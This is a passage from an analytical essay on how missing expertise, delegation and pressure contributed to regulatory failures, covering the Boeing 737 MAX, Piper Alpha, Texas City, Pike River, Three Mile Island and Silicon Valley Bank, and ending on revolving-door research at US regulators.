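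The report was still going through management review when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and managers then dropped it as "overtaken by events". Until then, the FAA relied on an emergency directive of 7 November 2018, which told crews how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. This again depended on pilots acting quickly and correctly. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months.

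Better information may not have been enough. The four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer who had every MCAS document might still have accepted it.

The panel thought that delegation could be safe, however much of the work a regulator delegates, as long as the regulator is sufficiently involved and supervises properly. It pointed out that most of the world's aviation authorities also delegate. Many of the panel's members presumably worked for agencies that depend on delegation, which makes them better informed about it but also less likely to question it. The panel's condition is also demanding, because a sufficiently involved regulator has to notice when a delegated item has become dangerous. On the MAX, the FAA depended on Boeing to point this out.

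### Missing skill, missing information or pressure

The three main US reviews agree on most of the facts but emphasise different causes. The international panel mainly stressed gaps in information. It described the FAA as having "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, and thought too few FAA specialists had worked on the project, possibly because of staff shortages. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), whose 2021 audit Gates described, also stressed gaps in information. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the process dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft. The auditors gave more attention than the panel to pressure. They described an FAA office constantly pressed to meet certification schedules, and Boeing managers who pushed for approvals without allowing time for a proper review.

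The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was the harshest. It blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. It also accused Boeing of planning to downplay MCAS. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not neutral, but the committee's 18-month investigation collected about 600,000 pages of records and had more evidence about motives than the panel did. The panel spent two weeks on Boeing's certification documents and looked mainly at technical questions.

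Missing information seems to be the best explanation for the MCAS approval itself. An FAA engineer with a single, current description of the software and time to read it would probably have asked more questions. Boeing withheld or played down some of this information, but the FAA also failed to connect what it had, including its own test pilots' knowledge of the low-speed change. An engineer responsible for the whole flight-control system might have made the connection.

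The assumption about pilots is better evidence of missing skill. The FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, in its certification organisation, and no tests were designed to examine the human factors of MCAS. A specialist would probably have known of research showing that pilots often take far longer than four seconds to respond. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, also told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that the FAA lacked the technical capability to certify complex systems such as those on the MAX.

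Unit members faced pressure, though it is harder to trace to a particular MCAS decision. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA proposed a $1.07 million penalty against Boeing, alleging among other things that it had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019. That case concerned the 787 factory in South Carolina and a period after the MAX was certified, so it shows a weakness in Boeing's system but does not explain the MCAS approval.

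Pressure or poor management can weaken oversight even when the regulator has the expertise, as an earlier case involving the 787 shows. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate committee that a colleague had warned FAA managers of a catastrophic fire risk because the aircraft's lithium-ion battery had no fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the aircraft anyway. After battery fires grounded the 787, the FAA required a steel containment box much like the one Collins's colleague had proposed. Hiring another battery expert would not have helped if managers overruled that person too.

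### The 2020 law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but restored some of the direct supervision the FAA had given up. The FAA must now approve each unit member and assign its own safety advisers to communicate with them. This should make it harder for a company to choose people who will defer to it or to filter what they tell the regulator.

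The Act also prohibits the FAA from delegating tasks on safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. For MCAS, someone at the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption before handing over the safety documents. However, the quality of such a check depends on the specialists who do it, and the FAA had very few.

Another part of the law required the FAA to review, by September 2021, whether it had enough technical staff. The FAA missed the deadline. By that December, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation was also complaining that the FAA had not proposed a rule requiring manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, although the law had required it to start work on one within 30 days.

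Congress also wanted the FAA to change how it certifies new versions of old aircraft, so that a manufacturer must analyse the whole aircraft and the combined effect of its changes. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office still lists two as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule, which let Boeing leave the old sensor out of its analysis of MCAS.

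The law extended whistleblower protection to employees of manufacturers and their suppliers, and ordered an independent panel to examine safety culture and delegation. In early 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's roughly 1,000 unit members did not clearly understand their role and feared retaliation if they spoke up, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. The panel also recognised that Boeing had reorganised the unit's management. Boeing (2025) later said that a growing share of unit members surveyed reported being able to work free from interference, though some may still have been afraid to complain.

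### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Boeing workers had opened the plug during a repair, and the four bolts that should have held it in place were missing when the aircraft left the factory.

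In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers well enough to ensure that they recorded any parts they removed and put them back. It also found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed. Boeing had repeatedly broken its own procedure for removing parts, but the FAA did not identify the pattern through its audits, enforcement and record-keeping, or use them to make sure that Boeing fixed it.

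The difficulty in this case was knowing where to look among thousands of jobs in a factory, and noticing that small violations kept recurring. The failure had little to do with the kind of expertise that MCAS required, since anyone can understand that a panel needs its bolts.

The Alaska accident is also weak evidence against delegation. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so one of the FAA's own inspectors must have signed off the Alaska aircraft in 2023. By then the cabin lining would have hidden the missing bolts. Taking back the final check did not help because the mistake happened earlier, on the production line, where the FAA was not watching closely enough.

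The inspector general's office found in October 2024 that the FAA had no effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories. FAA policy required only 18 audits a year for Boeing and all its suppliers, with deeper audits every two years, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). The FAA also had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system worked. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that some Boeing production workers were allowed to inspect their own work. The FAA agreed that this looked like a conflict of interest.

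After the accident, the FAA temporarily grounded similar aircraft and limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). The production limit was probably the stronger penalty, since $3.1 million is small for a company that lost more than $20 billion over the MAX crashes and grounding.

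### Delegation and staffing in 2026

The FAA has since returned much of Boeing's authority. It renewed the company's ODA for three years in May 2025. From that September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again been able to issue them for all new aircraft of both types, according to the FAA (2026).

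The FAA based this decision on eight months in which it saw comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both sets of inspectors checked aircraft from the same production lines over the same period. The results are better evidence than the FAA had in August 2023, when officials first tried to return the authority. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the inspector general found that those officials had used no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections.

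But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, and so may have been more careful. Both sets of inspectors could also have missed the same hidden faults, as the FAA's did with the Alaska bolts. The test covered only whether finished aircraft matched an approved design. The two MAX aircraft that crashed could have passed it, because MCAS was part of the approved design. The July decision does not let Boeing approve the designs of new versions, such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by itself.

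The FAA says the change will let its inspectors spend more time finding risks earlier in production, where the door-plug mistake occurred. It is less clear whether the agency has enough engineers to supervise Boeing's design work. The blog View from the Wing says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, with fewer than 100 historically assigned directly to Boeing, but gives no source for either figure. Even 400 would be few compared with the 40,000 or more engineers the blog attributes to Boeing.

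The inspector general has begun another audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, as *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* reported in November 2026. The audit will examine the FAA's recently revised method for deciding which manufacturers pose the most risk, and how the FAA checks manufacturers' systems for monitoring suppliers in the United States and abroad.

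## Specialist inspectors are cut or never hired: Piper Alpha, Texas City and Pike River

FAA engineers could tell that Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS was inadequate once they read it closely. The regulators of the Piper Alpha oil platform, the Texas City refinery and the Pike River coal mine had fewer people who could have spotted similar problems. There were explosions at all three sites, and in each case an inquiry found that inspectors had visited too rarely or looked at the wrong things.

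A generalist inspector can check guardrails, machine guards and accident records at almost any workplace, but it usually takes a specialist to work out whether a refinery tower could overflow or a mine's ventilation can clear its methane.

### Piper Alpha: an inspection weeks before the fire

On the night of 6 July 1988, staff on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea tried to restart a pump, not knowing that a safety valve was missing from it. Lord Cullen, the judge who ran the public inquiry, believed this caused the gas leak that led to the first explosion, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of the British Parliament. The explosions and fire killed 167 men.

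The Department of Energy oversaw both safety and oil production, which some saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. Its inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, at most five weeks before the disaster. Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The inspectors missed faults that Cullen considered clear-cut and easy to find.

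The inspectors had only sampled conditions on the platform, and Cullen made allowance for this. But sampling is a better excuse for missing a rare fault than a common one. If a fifth of a platform's maintenance records contained errors, an inspector who read 20 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding no errors.

A separate certifying authority, rather than the department's inspectors, checked whether the platform's modules could withstand a fire, as a minister told Parliament eight days after the disaster (Hansard, 1988). The platform's managers had received reports warning that a major fire would be "almost impossible to fight", according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*.

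Cullen found that "persistent undermanning and inadequate guidance" had made the inspections less effective. But he doubted that this type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety, even with enough inspectors. An inspector who spends a day examining equipment learns what condition it is in that day. The pump accident happened because one group of workers did not know what another had taken apart, and an inspector would have had to study how the company passed on such information to spot that risk.

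### Texas City: one trained team for the whole country

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal labour-safety agency, had introduced a process-safety rule in 1992 to prevent such accidents. The rule required companies to analyse their hazards, keep accurate information about equipment, control changes and maintain critical instruments. Because it was a management-system rule, enforcing it took people who could judge a company's analysis.

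OSHA planned to enforce the rule mainly through in-depth inspections. Inspectors would check that a company had each part of a safety programme, assess whether the programme met the rule, and then test it through interviews, data samples and on-site observation. OSHA expected each inspection to last weeks or months, and only trained inspectors with experience in the chemical industry could lead one.

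Federal OSHA rarely carried out planned in-depth inspections. It made nine from 1995 to March 2005, none of them at a refinery, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal body that investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules or impose fines. Five of the nine inspections took less than a month. States that run their own labour-safety programmes made another 48, including six at refineries. The targeted industries had 2,816 plants, so at that combined rate the average plant would get a planned in-depth inspection about once every 500 years. Federal OSHA also made 77 unplanned inspections, but these usually followed an accident or complaint and were narrower.

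An official in OSHA's Houston South office told the Board that the office had the country's only fully trained and experienced process-safety team, with three or four inspectors. A few other qualified inspectors worked elsewhere. OSHA did not supply the staffing records the Board requested, so the count rests on this one official's account. For comparison, Contra Costa County in California had five engineers who inspected each of its 48 most hazardous plants every three years. The United Kingdom had 105 inspectors for high-hazard sites, and a team of specialists spent 80 to 150 days a year inspecting each of its nine refineries.

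OSHA's one team was based in nearby Houston, but the agency had made only one planned process-safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998, under a local programme. It made no planned inspection in 2004, when three workers died there.

There were many problems for a specialist to find. For years BP had not completed the study of the unit's pressure-relief system that OSHA's rule required. Technicians had no current data sheet for the instrument that measured the level in the tower. A well-briefed generalist could have asked for both documents, but it would probably have taken an engineer to notice that BP's hazard analysis did not consider what would happen if the tower overfilled.

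After the explosion, OSHA found more than 300 wilful violations and fined BP over $21 million. In the previous 20 years it had proposed penalties of $270,255 at the site and collected $77,860.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that OSHA did not have enough trained and experienced inspectors. The Board traced the root causes to BP, where executives had cut budgets and focused on personal safety at the expense of process safety. They told the Texas City refinery to cut capital spending by a further 25% in 2005, although it had had three major accidents the year before.

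### Why a low injury rate says little about explosions

OSHA relied heavily on injury rates to decide where to inspect. Before the explosion, Texas City's rate of recorded injuries was a third of the industry average, despite the deaths in 2004.

Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. Boots and handrails prevent many of these but don't stop a tower from overflowing. Explosions are also too rare to show up reliably in the figures. Suppose two refineries record the same number of minor injuries, but one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year and the other a 1 in 50 chance. The second still has an 82% chance of getting through a decade without an explosion (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and its injury record would then look as good as the safer refinery's.

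OSHA already knew this. In 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. The following year OSHA reported to the President that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, and promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when setting priorities. During the 1990s, however, the agency began collecting injury data from individual workplaces. The Board thought this had helped OSHA target ordinary inspections but had probably also given injury rates more weight overall.

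The Board wanted OSHA to use measures that better reflect the process itself, such as how many of the problems found in a company's own safety reviews had been fixed.

### Pike River: two inspectors for 969 sites

On 19 November 2010 methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, killing 29 men. The *Commission's Report* (Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, 2012) described "a diminished mining inspectorate" that the Department of Labour had failed to resource, manage or support.

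Under a 1979 law, specialist inspectors had visited large coal mines weekly and small ones monthly, and mines could not start work until an inspector approved their plans. Men still died in the mines, including four in a fire in 1985. By the mid-1990s a Mining Inspection Group of 20 to 25 people did the work. In 1995 it had three coal inspectors and three mining engineers, but also eight support staff and several people who dealt with quarries or oil wells, so the group's total size exaggerates the later loss of coal expertise.

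In 1998 the government moved the group into the Department of Labour, which inspected almost every kind of workplace. Officials had argued that the move would save resources and give inspectors access to a wider range of skills, but a 1994 briefing had warned that branch managers would be responsible for "staff and activities they do not fully understand". Several inspectors resigned, and only two transferred. Between 2001 and 2008, the department had just one mining inspector for a total of about 28 months.

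In early 2010 New Zealand's Department of Labour had two mines inspectors, Michael Firmin and Kevin Poynter. They were responsible for eight underground coal mines, 21 open-cast coal mines, 11 metal mines, four tunnels and 925 quarries, many of which they never visited. In 1996–97 inspectors visited each underground coal mine an average of 8.7 times a year. By the late 2000s the plan was four visits a year, each lasting four to eight hours at a large mine, for a total of 16 to 32 hours.

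Firmin and Poynter were mining specialists working in a generalist organisation. Both held first-class mine manager's certificates, and the Royal Commission considered them adequately qualified. But two former mine managers could not be experts in all of rock stability, ventilation, gas and electrical systems, and the department had few specialists they could ask. Neither knew much about hydro mining, the method used at Pike River, in which high-pressure water cuts the coal. Firmin asked for training in ventilation, but managers said that inspectors only needed to check a company's systems and that anyone could do this. The department had not trained Firmin or Poynter to audit systems either.

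In February 2007 the company told Firmin that it planned to put the mine's main ventilation fan underground, where an explosion could disable it. Firmin was uneasy but found no rule in other countries against underground main fans, did not consult an expert, and let the plan go ahead. The commission found that the United States, Canada and two Australian states either required the main fan to be on the surface or assumed it would be.

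Methane ignited several times in the mine's access tunnel in November 2008. Poynter, who was still a trainee, got the company to stop using the cutting machine that had set it off. A former chief inspector of coal mines then telephoned to say that there had been ten ignitions in a fortnight and that work should stop until the ventilation improved. The company had told Poynter about only two. Poynter thought inspectors had no power to intervene because the rules did not specify a method of ventilation. But the rules required the company to take "all practicable steps" to supply fresh air, and the inspector had to judge whether it had. A goal-setting law had replaced the prescriptive one, and the department had not prepared its inspectors to apply it.

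By 2010 the mine's second emergency exit was a ventilation shaft with a ladder climb of about 110 metres, which would probably have been impossible in an emergency. Poynter told the mine manager in April that the shaft was unsuitable, and in August he asked in writing for a new exit "as soon as possible". In November the company produced a plan to finish one in mid-2011 at the earliest. Poynter was dissatisfied, but he had never set a deadline or ordered work to stop, because he feared that an order might fail in court and believed that it would need approval from someone more senior.

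The inspectors believed Pike River was a "best practice" company, partly because they had seen so little of its data. In January 2010 Poynter obtained 41 pages of accident records but had no time to read them. Gas charts from the weeks before the explosion showed repeated methane surges, and workers had been bypassing gas sensors. Poynter learned of this only at the commission's hearings.

The department's managers knew they had too few inspectors. In February 2010 an internal group warned them that the potential for catastrophe was "very real", but they decided against hiring a third inspector. The next month the department recorded the shortage in its risk register and noted "Reputational risk in an event". Recruitment would have been difficult anyway, because a mining inspector earned at most about NZ$76,000, which was low compared with salaries in industry and abroad.

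Neil Gunningham and David Neal, two outside experts the department hired after the explosion, thought the inspectors' workload was reasonable for such a small industry and that their informal approach was appropriate because the company had never resisted. The Royal Commission disagreed. Its view is better supported, since the company had repeatedly supplied information late and had started hydro mining without a usable second exit.

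The commission thought an effective regulator would probably have banned hydro mining from September 2010 until the mine had a proper exit. A ban would have given the company time to improve its ventilation and stopped it enlarging the void left by hydro mining, where methane was collecting. The exit itself would probably not have saved the men, who died during the explosion or soon after it.

### How the three cases differ

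The mines inspectorate responsible for Pike River declined in stages. The government merged a specialist group into a larger agency, and most of the specialists left. Managers who did not know the industry then decided how many inspectors it needed and what training they should have. One inspector had four managers in 11 years, each of whom initially assumed that mining was like any other work. Managers without industry knowledge are less able to notice what the agency has lost, so the damage can continue for years without further cuts.

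The other two regulators were short of specialist inspectors for different reasons. OSHA wrote a demanding rule but never built up the staff to enforce it. At Piper Alpha, the evidence points to understaffing and a poor method of inspection, and regulation was reorganised only after the disaster, as part of the remedy.

More specialists would probably have helped most at Texas City, which OSHA had hardly inspected. At Pike River, Poynter had already recognised that the exit was unsafe, and needed clear authority and a manager who would support an order to stop work. Extra inspectors on Piper Alpha might only have carried out more inspections of the same superficial kind.

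### What governments rebuilt

Britain accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace-safety regulator. Cullen had wanted a separate division there with its own specialist inspectors, according to Barrell (1992). Companies would have to submit a safety case for each installation.

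New Zealand's Department of Labour accepted that its regulation of underground coal mining had been inadequate. It set up a High Hazards Unit with extra money and a chief inspector for mines and quarries. The commission recommended a new agency devoted to health and safety (RNZ, 2012), and the government created WorkSafe New Zealand in 2013. The head of the ministry that had absorbed the department called the department's performance "not acceptable" (Engineering News' *Pike River report assigns no blame*) and agreed that a regulator should focus on preventing harm instead of protecting its reputation.

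In the United States, the Board advised OSHA to hire or develop specialised inspectors, CBS News reported. By 2025 the Board had closed all but one of its 26 recommendations from Texas City, according to ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary*. This suggests OSHA acted on the advice, but not that it still has enough specialists. The open recommendation asks OSHA to make companies review how organisational changes, such as mergers and staff cuts, could affect safety. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 budget that would cut funding for worker protection agencies, according to *Republican budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies* (Poydock, 2026).

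The White House wants to close the Chemical Safety Board, which has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million. It argues that the Board duplicates the work of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). But those agencies mainly look for violations of existing rules, as the former OSHA official Jordan Barab explained in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The Board can investigate causes that no rule covers, and it can examine the regulators more thoroughly than they are likely to examine themselves. The finding that OSHA had only one fully trained team came from the Board's Texas City report.

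President Trump has repeatedly proposed cutting the Board's funding to zero, and Congress has refused each time. In 2026 the House Appropriations Committee considered a smaller cut, from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster*. The Board had just begun investigating a 26 May accident that killed 11 people at a paper mill in Longview, Washington. In June the committee voted for $14 million instead, but the full House, the Senate and the president still had to approve it (KIRO 7, *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding*, 2026). The Board also had three vacant seats, according to a member of Congress quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*.

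## How far missing expertise explains regulatory failure

Accident inquiries can usually establish that a regulator lacked experts, but they have much more trouble establishing what difference those experts would have made. The Chemical Safety Board, for example, found that OSHA had only one fully trained process-safety team, but it could not show that a second team would have prevented the Texas City explosion.

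### Evidence drawn only from disasters

Most of the high-hazard plants that OSHA never inspected in depth before the Texas City refinery explosion had no such disaster. No inquiry studied why, because commissions are appointed only after accidents.

A common fault will turn up in most investigations even if it does no harm. Suppose 80% of the regulators of hazardous industries are short of specialists and the shortage has no effect on safety. Inquiries into accidents would still find a shortage in about 80% of cases. To tell whether shortages are linked to accidents, we would also need to know how common shortages are where no accident has happened. If inquiries found a shortage in 80% of accidents, but only 40% of regulators without an accident had one, the odds of an accident would be six times as high for regulators that were short of specialists. Even then, the shortage might not be the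 cause, since a fast-growing industry can both overload its regulator and have more accidents.

Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, while officials had to pick it out from many others, most of which came to nothing. Bennear (2017) observes in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* that analysts all too often find after a crisis that policy took too little account of extreme events. One of Bennear's examples is Hurricane Katrina, where the levees had been designed for "standard" hurricanes. Such a finding is almost inevitable, because if the levees had been stronger, there would have been no failure to investigate. Critics and lawmakers also tend to blame regulation first after a disaster, according to the work by Carrigan and Coglianese described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*.

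A proper test would measure the expertise of many regulators before anything went wrong, then compare accident rates in industries with similar hazards. Disasters are too rare for this to be practical. Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 1% in an industry with a well-staffed regulator and 2% in one with a thinly staffed regulator. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 years of records for each group, such as 46 years from each of 50 regulators.

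Near misses and serious violations are more frequent than accidents, so studying them would give an answer sooner. But skilled inspectors find more violations, which can make an industry look worse. A cheaper experiment would be to give reviewers with different training the same safety submission, with faults planted in it. This would show whether experts find more of the faults, but not whether their agencies act on what they find.

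The closest thing to a broad comparison is Christopher Carrigan's work on how agencies are organised. He compiled data on 144 US federal agencies and 1,062 programmes over six years, using scores from a government-wide assessment of programme performance. Regulators with several missions scored 32% lower on average than other regulators, according to a book review published by the Cato Institute. The data include agencies that had no disaster, so they avoid the main weakness of inquiries. They support the criticism that MMS had conflicting tasks, but the scores don't measure expertise or accidents.

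Without a good comparison, the next best evidence comes from cases where the regulator did have experts and failed anyway.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators mistakenly thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency water supply. Part of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

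After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that preventing such accidents would take fundamental changes in the organisation, procedures and, above all, attitudes of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After years without a serious accident, the belief that the plants were safe had become a conviction. The NRC had concentrated on equipment and on the sudden break of a large pipe, and had paid much less attention to small leaks, which were more likely, and to the operators who would have to deal with them.

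A similar incident had already occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. NRC staff looked into the incident but did not warn other plants about the operators' mistake.

GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which reviewed eight investigations of the accident, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its strategy for licensing and designing reactors. Additional nuclear engineers trained in the same strategy would probably have judged the problems the same way.

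Experts failed to act, but the NRC also lacked some expertise. It knew a great deal about reactors but much less about how people run them, a gap similar to the FAA's shortage of human-factors specialists forty years later. The two explanations overlap, because an agency that believes equipment is the main danger will hire people who understand equipment.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, though it involved no physical hazard, is a useful comparison because the bank's main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve, has advantages that most safety regulators lack. The Fed sets its own salaries outside the General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale. Most of its examiners work for the 12 regional Reserve Banks, whose employees are not civil servants and whose pay follows local markets more closely. These examiners generally earn more than General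 Schedule staff in similar jobs, though large banks can still outbid the Fed for senior people.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully. It put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

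The Fed's examiners had seen much of the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about how the bank would meet withdrawals but kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory. They had given it a good rating only months before, and some wondered whether it was reasonable to change it so quickly. They noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. Starting in 2022, supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to require the bank to fix its management problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

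Part of this was a shortage of skill and staff. When the bank was smaller, its examiners generally came from teams that oversaw small and medium-sized banks, and they may have had less experience of what a larger bank needed. Its scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while it was growing fast. Across the Fed, the supervision staff shrank by 3% from 2016 to 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%. A standard measure also misled examiners by classing the bank's deposits as stable because they were not the types that customers usually withdraw, although they belonged to a small, closely connected group of customers.

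Adding staff did not fix the problem. The Fed expanded the team from about 8 people to 20 in 2021, and the new team took a long time to make its first assessments. It then found serious weaknesses but waited for more evidence. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not support it. Reserve Bank supervisors had the authority to change ratings, but they usually sought agreement from Board staff in Washington.

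A binding rule might have helped more than another expert. The Fed relaxed its requirements for banks of this size in 2019. Under the old requirements, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to respond even if its examiners disagreed on a rating. The Fed thought the stricter rules might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient.

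The Fed was investigating itself. Its review appeared under Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, whose predecessor had overseen the changes the review criticised. Michelle Bowman, who later succeeded Barr, had wanted an outside review since 2023 and commissioned one in March 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026).

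The outside reviewers, Starling Advisory Group, agreed that supervisors had known, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022. They blamed unclear authority and a "culture of risk aversion" in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain (NBC Palm Springs, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, 2026). They did not think the 2018 changes to banking regulation had caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the review of trying to "rewrite history" and has objected to Starling's connections to Randal Quarles, who was the Fed's vice chair when the rules were relaxed. The Fed had released only a summary of the findings by 18 September, so outsiders could not check the evidence. Still, two reviews with opposite political leanings found that the Fed knew enough to act but did not.

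Bowman has since gone further, saying in a speech that none of the 54 formal findings the bank received between 2019 and its failure addressed its core financial risks (The Ritz Herald, *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*). That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 findings on liquidity and the 2022 finding on interest rates, unless Bowman means that they criticised the bank's procedures rather than the risks themselves. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) similarly compares the examinations to management consulting. On this view, the examiners were busy and capable but looking at the wrong things, so tougher supervision of the same kind would not have helped.

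The Fed's inspector general had found the same pattern in a 2011 review of 35 failed banks. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 account of that review, many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time to make managers deal with them. This review also covered only failures, so it could not show how often examiners were equally slow with banks that recovered, or how often early action saved a bank.

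Examiners may now be less willing to act. Bowman has cut staff and wants examiners to focus on major financial risks. Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* quotes unnamed people who say that some interpreted the new policies as a signal not to be tough, and that supervisors took some examiners off their work after banks complained to Bowman. If those accounts are right, the changes may strengthen the caution that Starling criticised.

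### The hope of a job in industry

Higher pay might also affect how officials behave, because it makes a later job in industry less tempting. Researchers have two opposing theories about the effect of that temptation. Officials might go easy on companies that could later hire them. Or, if companies want to hire people who understand the rules and can handle difficult cases, ambitious officials have a reason to learn a lot and be tough.

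deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested these theories on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study 196 were still at the SEC, 37 had left for other employers, and the remaining 103 or so had joined private law firms. For each case, the researchers recorded the damages, whether the SEC referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive.

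SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, and did no worse on the other two measures. The effect was strongest for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC, where one would most expect favours. Compared with lawyers whose future employer ranked in the middle of the study's scale of SEC work, those whose future employer ranked three-quarters of the way up won 28% more in damages. They were also 6.8% more likely to have a case lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive.

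The best lawyers may both win more and get better job offers, though the result held after adjustment for law school, experience and each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving. For oversight, it may not matter much whether ability or ambition explains the result, since the public got tougher enforcement either way.

On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington, who had easier access to senior officials, and among those who later joined firms with many former SEC staff. These lawyers may have had more to gain from connections than from a reputation for toughness. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms got much the same results as their colleagues.

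The study's biggest limitation is that it starts only after the SEC has filed a civil case. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could do so more discreetly by never bringing the case. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told The New York Times that former SEC employees had dealt with current ones long before investigations reached litigation. The researchers tried to address this by examining cases with heavy media coverage, which the SEC would have struggled to drop. They found no sign of leniency, but this evidence is indirect. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research on SEC staff moves inconclusive.

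Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for US federal or state bank regulators. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when and where enforcement was strict. If officials went easy on banks in return for jobs, fewer should have left under those conditions. Many more people also joined the regulators when and where enforcement was strict, and this link was about six times as strong as the one with departures.

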